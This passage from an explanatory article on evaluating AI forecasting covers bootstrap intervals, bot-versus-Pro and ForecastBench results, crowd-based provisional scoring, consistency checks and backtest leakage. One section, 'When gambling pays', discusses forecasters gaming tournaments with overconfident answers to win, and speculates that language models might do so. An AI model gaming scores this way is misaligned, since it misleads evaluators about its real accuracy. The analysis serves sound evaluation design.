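A large number of comparisons can rest on a small number of outcomes. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) chose 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and prepared an anonymous summary of about 500 words for each. Over three days in the autumn of 2025, they showed the summaries to 19 language models two at a time and asked which project would raise more. Each model compared every pair twice, once in each order, which gave 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons per model based on only 30 fundraising outcomes.

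A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects. The researchers deposited the forecasts in an online archive before the results were known, so this was a live evaluation.

The measure of success was the rank correlation between the predicted order and the order of the sums raised, where guessing would give 0. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 0.74. The investors scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. Gemini put 79% of the pairs in the right order. The best investor got 67% right according to the paper's detailed results, although its introduction and discussion give the figure as about 60%.

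Each model made 870 choices, but only 30 projects had outcomes. If one project does unexpectedly well, the right answer changes in up to 29 pairings. Treating the 435 distinct pairs as independent would put 79% and 67% four standard errors apart, which looks conclusive.

Csaszar and colleagues avoided this mistake. They drew 30 projects at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, recalculated all the scores, and did this 10,000 times. The difference of 0.29 between Gemini and the best investor had a p-value of 0.063, which meets the 10% threshold they had chosen but not the usual 5% one. The evidence that Gemini beat the managers was much stronger, with a difference of 0.55 and a p-value of 0.001.

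The paper plots 90% intervals for the correlations but doesn't list their endpoints. A textbook approximation for 30 projects gives intervals of about 0.54 to 0.86 for Gemini and 0.15 to 0.67 for the best investor. The gap between the two could easily have been very different with another 30 projects.

The study is even less informative about which model is best. Of the 253 pairs of forecasters, 96 differed significantly at the 10% level, and about 25 would have done so by chance if all the forecasters had been equally good. The researchers repeated the test with the models alone on 26 new projects. Gemini's correlation fell to 0.63, below the 0.69 scored by a version of OpenAI's GPT-5, and the smaller GPT-5 Mini dropped from 0.71 to 0.49. The new projects were harder to rank because more of them raised almost nothing, but some decline was likely anyway, since luck helps determine which models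 score highest in any small test.

Repeating the forecasts doesn't solve this problem. Csaszar and colleagues ran four of the models ten times each and combined the answers, and on average the results hardly changed. They explain this with the design effect, by which ten runs with a correlation of 0.9 give about as much information as 1.1 independent runs.

The effective sample is even smaller when money is the measure, because most of the result depends on two ventures. The researchers also calculated how much the projects in each forecaster's top five had raised, as a share of what the best possible five had raised. Two projects, a controller ring for keyboard users and a modular vacuum cleaner, had together raised over $910,000, so putting both in the top five secured 78% of the maximum. This probably explains why every forecaster ended up either above 83% or below 50%. It also explains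 how the managers, whose overall ranking was hardly better than chance, could reach 85% when the best investor got 50%.

The university's announcement, *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026), described the best models as "significantly more accurate" than the human experts but gave no intervals. The models were probably better at this task, given their lead over the managers and their good results on the second set of projects. It is much less certain how large their lead is over a skilled investor, especially since only three investors took part.

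### When gambling pays

Correlated questions also reward the gamble mentioned earlier, in which a system forecasts as if it already knew who would win an election. Suppose every question in a tournament depends on one event with a 50% chance. An honest forecaster says 50% throughout and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. The gambler scores 0 if the guess is right and 1 if it is wrong, so it beats the honest forecaster half the time, even though its expected score of 0.5 is twice as bad.

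If an event has a 50% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 60% beats an honest rival half the time, just as one who says 100% would. The expected score for saying 60% is only 0.01 worse than the honest 0.25. Against other forecasters who exaggerate, though, the most extreme correct forecast wins, so competition pushes forecasts toward 0% or 100%.

A shared event can make luck look like skill even if it doesn't fully determine each outcome. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin toss sets the probability of "yes" to either two thirds on every question or one third on every question. A forecaster who always says one half is honest and has the best expected score. But with many questions, that forecaster almost always loses to whoever bet on the correct side of the coin.

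Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted arranging his answers to maximize his chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. They don't know whether language models use such strategies, and they note that the models' forecasts aren't very consistent with one another. Even without such a strategy, if a developer tests many models with different biases, the top scorer may just have been overconfident in the right direction.

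The best defence is to use questions that depend on many unrelated events. Suppose that a tournament has the same number of questions on each of several independent 50/50 events, and the gambler guesses every event with full confidence. To beat the honest score of 0.25, the gambler has to be wrong on fewer than a quarter of them:

| Independent events | Chance that the gambler beats the honest forecaster |
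|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.6% |

The more gamblers compete, the more likely it is that one of them beats the honest forecaster by luck. With 20 events and 100 gamblers who guess independently, the chance that at least one does is 45%.

Organizers can repeat the whole test and look for entries that do well every time. Paleka and colleagues warn that each new round of a backtest needs a new as-of date as well as new resolution dates. If two sets of questions both ask the system to forecast from September 2024, the result of the 2024 American election can affect the answers in both, even if they resolve in different months of 2025. They also suggest borrowing from finance, where investors judge a fund by how much its returns vary as well as by their average.

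Evaluators can also resample events, the way Csaszar and colleagues resampled projects, to calculate an interval for the difference between two forecasters. They group questions that depend on the same event, draw whole groups at random with repeats, and recalculate the difference, repeating the draw and recalculation thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. If a few events produced most of the lead, the interval will be wide.

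This method needs a reasonable number of groups. If one election decides every question, there is only one group, so every repetition gives the same answer and the interval shrinks to a single point. The evaluator has to recognize that the test contained only one outcome. They also have to decide which questions belong together, which isn't always possible in advance. Paleka and colleagues point out that an event like the COVID-19 pandemic can affect almost every question in a tournament.

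## Do AI forecasters now match the best human forecasters?

On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters, though they were clearly behind in mid-2025. The evidence for this change comes from several tests with different weaknesses, and no live test has yet compared today's systems with superforecasters on the same questions.

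### Early claims from backtests

The first claims of parity came from tests on past events. In 2024, Phan and colleagues reported that their system had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 resolved Metaculus questions, slightly better than the crowd's 0.0952. The system's original forecasts had scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. It beat the crowd only after Platt scaling, which fits a curve to earlier forecasts and outcomes to correct systematic over- or underconfidence. The researchers didn't apply the same correction to the crowd's forecasts. Another forecasting researcher, Danny Halawi, informally tried a different set of questions and couldn't reproduce the result. Critics also suspected leakage, since Google can misdate articles in its search results.

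*AIA Forecaster* (2025) made a more careful case for a system in which several AI agents search the web and forecast separately, a supervising model reconciles their answers, and Platt scaling adjusts the final probability. On two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved, the system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.111. The 0.003 difference could easily be luck, since detecting even a gap of 0.01 can take more than a thousand questions. The developers also found leaked information in 1.65% of the search results.

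The developers then tested the system live on 64 prediction-market questions in August 2025, and it scored 0.1002. This removed the leakage problem, but it compared the system with market prices, not with superforecasters. They acknowledged that 64 questions were too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

### Metaculus Pros against teams of bots

Metaculus had meanwhile begun comparing bots with its Pros in live tournaments. According to its report on the second quarter of 2025, it released about 50 questions a week to the bots, which had two hours to answer each one. Ten Pros answered a random sample of the same questions and had two days for each. The Pros could read and discuss one another's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots.

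Metaculus formed a bot team from the ten bots that ranked highest on the questions the Pros hadn't answered, then scored the team on the other questions. Choosing the team on the questions used for the comparison would have favoured bots that had been lucky there. For yes-or-no questions, the team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The two teams' *head-to-head score* is a peer score with only two participants:

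head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability),

where both probabilities are the ones given to the outcome that occurred. If the Pros gave it 50% and the bots 41%, the score is −20. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
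| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The Pros beat the bots in all four comparisons in 2024 and 2025, three times by a statistically significant margin. In the second quarter of 2025, every Pro beat every bot. The Pros' lead seems to have grown over that year, but the intervals are too wide to establish a trend. Bots did badly on the multiple-choice and numerical questions that Metaculus introduced in 2025. Newer bots nonetheless improved on older ones. Metaculus's bot based on GPT-4o, which barely changed, fell from 4th place in the first tournament to 82nd of 96 in the fourth as newer models entered.

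But in the next comparison, in spring 2026, Metaculus found that the Pros and the bots were almost even on average. The Pros did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, although the bots often won by larger margins. The interval was less than half as wide as in mid-2025, with about the same number of questions. The gap between the teams' scores varied much less from one question to the next, which suggests that their forecasts had become more alike.

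The Pros won again in summer 2026, by 0.26 points per question, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026). The p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would nearly always differ by at least that much. The approximate interval in the table is calculated from this p-value. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is less precise.

Individual results still favoured the Pros. In spring, nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot, though this ranking used total points, which penalized bots that had missed questions. By summer, only four Pros ranked above every bot. Parity also applies only to the strongest bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, far below the top ten.

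### When a difference is not significant

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good, because it may have been too imprecise to detect a real difference. People have been tempted to make that mistake with two of the results in the table. The bots' score of −8.9 at the end of 2024 also wasn't significantly different from zero, but the interval included a Pro lead of almost 19 points, which is too large to call parity.

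To show that two forecasters are practically equal, an evaluator has to decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then show that the interval excludes anything larger. If the limit were 5 points, a gap of that size would mean the bots gave the right answer a 47.6% probability when the Pros gave it 50%. The spring 2026 interval fits within that limit, but the summer interval extends slightly beyond it, and all the earlier ones also exceed it. The 5-point limit is only an illustration, since Metaculus didn't set one beforehand and it is easy to pick a convenient limit after seeing the results.

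Judging by the spring and summer tournaments, if the best bots are still worse than the Pros on questions like these, they are probably worse by only a few points.

### The July 2026 report on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity in July 2026, sooner than most people had expected. In the institute's February survey, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the superforecaster score on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The institute's own trend line from October 2025 was closer, with parity projected for November 2026 and a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

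The institute tested whether each leading system's score differed from the superforecasters' by more than chance would explain. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that if the two forecasters were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in seven. That is only weak evidence of a difference, but it doesn't show that the two are equally good. Of the four results, Cassi's is the most convincing evidence of a match with the superforecasters, because the gap was so small.

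AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions by May, and 17 entries ranked above them on the preliminary leaderboard by July. On market questions, Cassi's system became the first named AI entry to rank above the superforecasters.

That lead was small. In August, Dominus put Cassi's adjusted market score at −0.0220 (interval −0.0403 to −0.0055) and the superforecasters' at −0.0173 (interval −0.0354 to −0.0016). Lower scores are better, but the intervals largely overlap. The institute judged the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

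The human baseline still comes from a single round, held in July 2024 with 39 superforecasters, and has the extrapolation problems described earlier.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment replied eight days after the July report, objecting in part to the conditions in which the superforecasters worked. They forecast mostly alone, had to answer many questions in a short time, and didn't update their answers. Good Judgment says that each question had about eight forecasters on average, while even its smallest commissions typically use 16 or more, who can discuss the question and revise their forecasts. It also cites randomized trials in which teams did better than individuals. If teams would have done better here too, the 2024 score understates what superforecasters can do, and an AI could match it without matching them at their best.

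A reader of the institute's October 2025 announcement raised the opposite complaint. The benchmark compares one AI system with the median of a group of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than a typical member. This complaint is fair for a single language model, but less so for Cassi's system, which combines the forecasts of several models.

Good Judgment also objects that many dataset questions depend on long historical records, which a computer can analyse much faster than a person. The institute agrees that AI may have an advantage there, and it gives special weight to market questions because they often require judgement about one-off events. Good Judgment replies that a database could settle some market questions too. The two sides mostly agree about which kinds of question are hard, but they disagree about how many market questions are of that kind, and neither has published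 a count.

The short horizons are a more serious limitation. Only some of the questions have resolved, and Good Judgment notes that these are disproportionately dataset questions with early resolution dates. Of the 90 market questions that superforecasters answered in 2024, 57 had resolved by August 2026, and the institute acknowledges that rankings may shift as the rest resolve. If humans are better at forecasting several years ahead, the current scores would barely reflect it.

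Superforecasters also object that new AI entries arrive every two weeks, so eventually one may pass the human score by luck. This has happened at least on the preliminary leaderboard, where four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026, but only one still did by mid-April, after more questions had resolved. The institute's main safeguard is to wait 50 days before adding an entry to the tournament leaderboard. The wait gives luck more time to even out, but it doesn't correct for the hundreds of entries that have competed.

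Superforecasters and AI systems could settle much of this by answering the same questions at the same time. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch proposes such a contest on behalf of Good Judgment, with the same information and scoring rules for both sides. He points out that Metaculus's Pros are not superforecasters, so the bots' near-tie with the Pros doesn't show that AI matches superforecasters. No AI company had accepted his proposal when he wrote.

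The institute planned a new superforecaster round for the fall of 2026 to replace the 2024 forecasts, but no results appear to have come out by the start of December. Good Judgment worries that the round will repeat the first one's design, so the new human score would still come from forecasters working alone.

### Reading the crowd forecast

The July report compares systems that could see the crowd's forecast on market questions, so a system could match the crowd just by copying it. GPT-4.5 came close to copying it, with a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the prices in its prompts.

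To match the crowd independently, an AI system would have to be as accurate without seeing the crowd's forecast. If it has seen that forecast as a market price, the useful measure is how much more accurate it is than the price. A system that beats the price must have used information or reasoning that the price didn't reflect.

The superforecasters saw market prices too, and some relied on them. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Both Cassi and the superforecasters started from a crowd forecast, so comparing them is fair in this respect. But parity on market questions means only that they improved on the price by similar amounts, and the improvements were small. A system that submitted the market price from the day forecasts were due would have an adjusted score of 0. The upper end of the superforecasters' interval is −0.0016, so even their advantage over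 copying the price is only just distinguishable from luck.

After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, no entry reliably beat the market. He argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should still be tested separately, because other people had singled them out before he began his analysis. Tested on their own, both beat the market (p = 0.004 for Cassi and p = 0.017 for the superforecasters). His argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for its high score, and that score is based partly on questions that are also in Dominus's data.

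Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, estimated that leading language models added almost nothing to a market price across 25 ForecastBench rounds, and that newer models did no better. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, though only one round of human forecasts was available. The paper is a self-published preprint, and its conclusion about leading models may not apply to a specialized system like Cassi's.

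Good Judgment describes a related Financial Times backtest on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning before the April 2026 meeting relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment contrasts this with its superforecasters, who were 100% sure of a rate cut in September 2025 when the market probability was in the low 90s. They were right, but this is weak evidence of better judgement. When the market probability is above 90% and the event happens, having been certain improves the Brier score by less than 0.01. A forecaster who is always certain will eventually be badly wrong.

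### The Metaculus Cup

On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition open to people and bots. AI systems also finished second and fifth, and humans finished third and fourth. In the previous Cup, the best AI came third. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of a cruise ship, according to the Hindustan Times. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it, yet it beat the bots of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

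The result shows that bots can now win an open competition against hundreds of entrants. It is weaker evidence about how they compare with the best human forecasters, because the human entrants selected themselves. Strong forecasters may have stayed away, and the humans were competing for shares of a prize pool of only $5,000. Telling the Future compares Cup results to exhibition matches, though its author works with Preseen, one of the competing startups.

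Many entrants also take little part. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3%, but it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, which put it below the middle of that group. Points accumulate over the life of each question, so an entrant gains from answering many questions early and keeping the forecasts up to date. A bot can easily do that every day, while a person with a job may not. Persistence is an advantage in practice, but a Cup score doesn't separate it from good judgement.

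The Cup lasts four months, so it doesn't cover forecasts about the next several years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI startup Mantic, believes that people still have an edge on those questions, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this. AI may also be weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, says that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought it was still worse than top superforecasters on conditional ones.

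### Why the human score is not a ceiling

A human baseline makes a benchmark easier to interpret because most people have some idea of what an expert can do. But it measures how well particular people did under particular conditions, and those conditions can change. People now forecast with the help of AI. In one study with 991 participants, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved their accuracy by 24% to 28%. A bot that ties with Metaculus's Pros today is therefore matching people who may be relying on AI. The Pros have better AI tools than they did in 2024, although those Metaculus asked said that learning to work as a team had helped them more.

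AI systems could also do better than the superforecasters' median, so the institute describes it as a reference point and doesn't consider ForecastBench finished even though some systems have reached it. On the 57 market questions that had resolved by August, the superforecasters' plain Brier score was 0.083, against 0.100 for the market. Some of the remaining 0.083 is irreducible error, but nobody knows how much. If AI systems keep lowering their scores on comparable questions, that will show that people had been missing something predictable. If the scores level off, it will be harder to tell whether the remaining error is irreducible or better methods could still reduce it.

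## What does the wait cost, and what can be learned before events resolve?

ForecastBench makes new systems wait 50 days before they appear on its tournament leaderboard because Bastani and colleagues found that it takes about that long to estimate a system's accuracy reliably. OpenAI's GPT-5 took part in its first round on August 31, 2025, so it could appear on October 20 at the earliest. Rounds start only every two weeks, so a model released just after one starts may wait more than 60 days for its ranking.

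The best AI models often lose their lead faster than that. The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, but no later model has led for much more than three months. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

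A typical leader on Epoch's index would therefore lose its lead at about the time ForecastBench published its ranking. The index covers general ability rather than forecasting, though, and people keep using models after newer ones overtake them. A 50-day delay matters little for tracking progress from year to year, but a lot for choosing between this month's models.

The wait affects developers most. FutureSearch (2026), a company that builds forecasting agents, calls a live ranking "the slowest feedback loop in AI". A developer who waited 50 days for the result of each change before making the next could test about seven changes a year. Running several versions side by side is faster but costs more.

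The Forecasting Research Institute ranks a system sooner on its preliminary leaderboard, once at least 225 of the system's dataset questions have resolved, typically about 10 days after submission. But this early ranking covers only very short-term forecasts. ForecastBench (2025) describes a design in which systems forecast each dataset question 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead, and 1, 3, 5 and 10 years ahead. After 10 days only the 7-day forecasts have come due, and after 50 days only the 7-day and 30-day ones.

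The ranking can change even after 50 days. Dominus cites the institute's own analysis, in which only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter of the market ranking stayed there.

Evaluators have several ways to learn something before events resolve, but each substitutes earlier evidence for the outcome they want to measure.

### Questions that resolve quickly

Metaculus runs a contest called MiniBench, in which bots answer automatically written questions that resolve soon after they open. In a Metaculus survey of bot developers, 54% said the contest helped them improve their systems. Developers get quick feedback, and the answers can't already be in a model's training data.

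Sports forecasts also resolve quickly, since matches have fixed dates and official scores. Schröder and colleagues collected forecasts for their World Cup benchmark, LLM-SoccerArena, when each match's stage of the tournament opened, then about 24 hours and about 2 hours before kickoff. The tournament took less than six weeks.

Even so, 104 matches were too few to rank the seven models. Each model gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and average Brier scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546 on the older 0-to-2 scale. None of the 21 pairs of models differed significantly after a correction for the number of tests. The researchers are extending the benchmark to the English, German and Spanish leagues, which together play up to 29 matches in a full week and could supply as many results as the World Cup about every four weeks.

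Quick results are a good guide to long-range forecasting only if the system that forecasts next week best also forecasts next year best. No published study seems to have tested this directly. Some overlap is likely, because finding relevant information, knowing how often similar events happen and avoiding overconfidence help at any horizon, but the importance of each skill changes. Whether a country will have more riots next week than last month depends mostly on recent counts, so a system with the latest data and a sensible rule will do well. A forecast five years ahead depends on elections, wars and the economy, and the latest count is much less useful.

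LLM-SoccerArena asked seven models 15 longer-term questions before the tournament began, such as who would win each group and who would be champion. Each model answered with and without web search and with two different prompts, which gave 28 sets of forecasts. In these forecasts, 91% of the picks for group winners were right, but all 28 picked Portugal in a group that Colombia won. For champion, 18 picked France and only five picked Spain, which won. The models agreed on so many answers that 15 questions were too few to rank them meaningfully, and there was no reliable ranking on individual matches to compare such a ranking with.

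FutureSearch reports that its agent won a MiniBench contest, was leading the slower summer 2026 FutureEval tournament at the time of the report, and ranked above the median superforecaster on ForecastBench. These results would fit with short-term skill carrying over to slower questions, but they are one company's account of one agent, and most of the ForecastBench questions that have resolved were also short-term.

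ForecastBench's data could provide a better test, because each system forecasts the same dataset questions at several horizons. Researchers could rank the systems on their 7-day forecasts and on their one-year forecasts from the same rounds, then measure how closely the rankings agree. Rounds from 2024 and much of 2025 already have one-year outcomes. The ten-year forecasts from the first rounds will not resolve until 2034.

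### Scoring against the crowd

Many unresolved questions have a crowd forecast, which an evaluator can use in place of the outcome until the question resolves. ForecastBench's 2024 design scored unresolved market questions this way. The method works well for weak systems, because the crowd is usually much closer to the truth than they are, but it stops working when a system becomes as good as the crowd.

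Suppose an event has a true probability p, the crowd's forecast is c and the system's forecast is q. The provisional score is (q − c)², which can be written as

(q − c)² = (q − p)² + (c − p)² − 2(q − p)(c − p).

The evaluator wants (q − p)², the system's own squared error. The crowd's squared error, (c − p)², is the same for every system that answers the question, so it doesn't affect their order. The product at the end can distort the ranking. If a system's errors are unrelated to the crowd's, the product averages out to zero over many questions and the provisional scores rank the systems correctly. But if a system tends to be wrong in the same direction as the crowd, the product lowers its score and makes it look better than it is. A system that copies the crowd gets a perfect score of zero even when the crowd is wrong.

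For example, say the true probability is 50%, the crowd says 30%, system A says 45% and system B copies the crowd. A's provisional penalty is 0.0225 and B's is 0. A's expected Brier score once the event resolves is 0.2525, and B's is 0.29. B therefore ranks ahead of A before the event resolves, even though A's forecast is better.

Metaculus ran into a similar problem when it tuned a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to bring its forecasts closer to those of the Metaculus community. The new prompt beat the original by that measure. But on about 350 questions in the live tournament of fall 2025, it averaged 2.76 points per question, against 4.71 for the original. Metaculus suggested several possible reasons, including community forecasts that were out of date and tuning questions that didn't resemble the ones in the tournament.

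Waiting a little makes the crowd a better standard. Dominus compared two crowd forecasts made ten days apart for each of 3,175 resolved market questions. The Brier score improved from 0.0843 for the earlier forecasts to 0.0767 for the later ones. If the crowd in the example got the information system A already had and moved from 30% to 44%, A's provisional penalty would fall to 0.0001 and B's would rise to 0.0196. A system's skill can therefore show up well before the event resolves, but only if the crowd has caught up.

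It also helps to know whether a system has read the crowd's forecast. In LLM-SoccerArena, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's forecasts, made with web search two hours before kickoff, scored 0.497, and the bookmakers' final odds scored almost the same, 0.498. Models with web search mentioned betting markets or odds in their explanations 60 percentage points more often than models without it. Some of the agreement with the bookmakers may therefore come from reading their odds.

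### Checking forecasts against each other

Some forecasting errors can be found before the event resolves. Suppose a forecaster gives event A a probability of 0.6 and gives 0.5 to A not happening. If she is willing to bet at those odds, she will pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if A happens and 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. She spends 1.10 and gets back 1 either way, so she is certain to lose 0.10.

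Her Brier score is also certain to be worse than it could have been. If she lowers both forecasts by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45, they add up to 1. The sum of her two squared errors then falls from 0.41 to 0.405 if A happens, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't. The guaranteed gain of 0.005 is half the square of the original discrepancy of 0.1. It is tiny compared with the remaining error, which no check of this kind can detect.

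In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) looked for such contradictions in the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which could search for news. They used 1,587 ForecastBench questions and had another model write related ones. Some were about the opposite event, and others listed alternatives of which exactly one had to happen. In a third group, one event implied another. For example, a candidate who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%.

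The contradictions were large. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but their sum was typically off by about 0.28 on market questions and 0.13 on dataset questions (root mean square, which gives extra weight to big misses). Similarly, exactly four teams reach the World Cup semifinals, so the 48 teams' probabilities of getting there should add up to 4, but in several of the forecasts they didn't.

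Consistency seems to be related to accuracy. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Paleka and others that found the two to be correlated. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* uses consistency to rank forecasting agents. It looks for forecasts that are implausible together, even if they break no rule of probability. For example, an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria imply that Austria would be invaded in seven out of eight such cases.

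A language model reviews each agent's forecasts for problems like this and revises them. The agent's consistency score is the average change per question, in percentage points. The most consistent of nine agents scored 0.96 and was also the most accurate, while the least consistent scored 2.04 and was the least accurate. Across all nine, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85.

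With only nine agents, some of them built on the same model, that correlation could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 0.97. FutureSearch was also testing its own product idea, and it used past events. It reports that consistency separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents with statistical significance, while Brier scores separated 22. This shows that consistency is less noisy, but not that it identifies the better forecasters. The reviewing model's own beliefs also affect the score, so an agent that disagreed with it for good reasons would look inconsistent.

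A forecaster can be consistent and badly wrong. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to an event whose true probability is 20%, and 10% to its opposite. The two forecasts are consistent because they add up to 100%, but their expected Brier score is 0.65. Always answering 50% to an event and its opposite is also consistent. FutureSearch accepts this but argues that a set of reasonable forecasts can be both consistent and wrong only if their errors are coordinated, which it considers difficult. However, one mistaken assumption, such as who will win an election, can coordinate the errors, because the forecasts based on it will fit with one another.

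Yuan and colleagues found that making forecasts consistent can make them either more or less accurate. They tried two methods that removed every contradiction they measured, so both would get a perfect score on the same consistency check. Changing each forecast as little as possible until the set was consistent improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking a language model without special training to reconcile the forecasts made the score 4.0% worse.

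A third method, a language model that the researchers trained to reconcile forecasts, left 10% to 18% of the contradictions in place but improved the Brier score by 9.3%. The improvement fell to 2.7% when the model was not shown the original forecaster's written reasoning, which contained evidence, missing from the probabilities alone, about which of two conflicting forecasts deserved more trust.

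### Correcting a judge with a few outcomes

When a system produces work instead of probabilities, a judge can score it immediately, and the evaluator can use the few outcomes known so far to correct for the judge's errors. Statisticians call one version of this *prediction-powered inference*.

Suppose an AI system drafts 10,000 grant applications, and a language model judge estimates each one's chance of success. The average estimate is 0.70. Funders have decided 200 of the applications so far. For each of these, the evaluator subtracts the judge's estimate from the outcome (1 for a grant, 0 for a rejection). The average difference is −0.08, so the judge overestimated the success rate of these 200 by eight percentage points. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62.

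The uncertainty comes from adding two averages, the judge's score over 10,000 applications and the gap over 200. The variance of an average is the variance of a single item divided by the number of items. If the 200 are a random sample, the two averages vary almost independently, so their variances add up:

standard error = √(σ_f² / 10,000 + σ_d² / 200),

where σ_f is the standard deviation of the judge's scores and σ_d is the standard deviation of the gaps. If these are 0.3 and 0.4, the standard error is √(0.000009 + 0.0008) ≈ 0.028, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.68.

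Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having only 200 outcomes. Observing 800 would roughly halve the interval, while scoring a million applications instead of 10,000 would barely narrow it.

The judge still helps, because the 200 outcomes alone would give a standard error of 0.034, and it would take about 290 outcomes to match the precision of the combined estimate. But if the judge's scores were unrelated to the outcomes, the gaps between scores and outcomes would vary more than the outcomes do. The standard error would rise to 0.040, and the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. A refined version of the method avoids this by giving the judge less weight when its scores predict outcomes poorly.

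All of this assumes that the 200 decided applications are a random sample. In practice, funders often reject weak applications at an early screening and spend months on the rest, so the first 200 decisions would include too many rejections. Suppose that the judge was exactly right, on average, about the other 9,800. The true success rate is then 0.70 − 0.08 × 200/10,000 = 0.698. The correction has turned a nearly perfect estimate of 0.70 into 0.62, and the interval from 0.56 to 0.68 misses the truth. In general, the bias is

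(1 − w) × (average gap among early items − average gap among late items),

where w is the share of items that have resolved. Collecting more early decisions narrows the interval around the wrong value.

The problem can be even worse for forecasts. Suppose there are 1,000 questions about whether something will happen within a year. The events happen in 30% of cases, spread evenly over the year, and the forecaster correctly gives each one a 30% chance. After three months, 75 questions have resolved, all "yes", because a question can't resolve "no" until the year ends. The outcomes exceed the forecasts by 0.70 on average, and adding that gap to the 30% forecast gives a "corrected" estimate that all 1,000 events will happen.

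The evaluator can prevent this by choosing 200 items at random at the start and waiting until all of them have outcomes, but then the slowest item determines the delay. The evaluator can instead give more weight to kinds of items that are underrepresented among the early outcomes. For instance, if questions about wars tend to resolve late and are rare in the early sample, each one that has resolved can count for several. This works only if some items of every kind have resolved, so it can't be used for a new set of ten-year questions.

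### Testing on past events

Backtesting, in which a system forecasts past events as if from an earlier date, is probably the most common way to avoid the wait.

Backtesting makes large tests possible. According to FutureSearch, the Good Judgment Project, which first identified superforecasters, resolved about 500 questions in four years. FutureSearch's own backtest, BTF-3, has about 1,900 questions from May and June 2026. Agents research them in a frozen copy of the web, and the company can run and score the whole test within hours.

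The agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was clearly ahead on the 1,430 questions that all nine agents had answered, but even these didn't separate the next four, whose Brier scores were within 0.004 of one another.

A backtest can cover only a limited period. The as-of date should fall after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the stated end date of its training data, because otherwise the model may have learned the outcome in training. The newest models, which developers most want to test, therefore have the fewest suitable questions. Claude Opus 5 has a stated cutoff of May 2026, very close to the dates of the BTF-3 questions. FutureSearch looked for signs that the model already knew the answers and found none, but still treats that agent's lead as more provisional than the other results.

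Current models can't be fairly tested on ten-year forecasts. For the outcome to be known today, a model would have to forecast as if it were ten years ago, and every current model has learned from text written since then.

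## How do answers reach a model that is tested on past events?

Paleka and colleagues trace leakage in backtests to the model's training data, the search engine and the choice of questions. Leakage can happen without intent to cheat, and it can't be detected from the score alone because a leaked answer looks just like a good forecast.

### What the model learned in training

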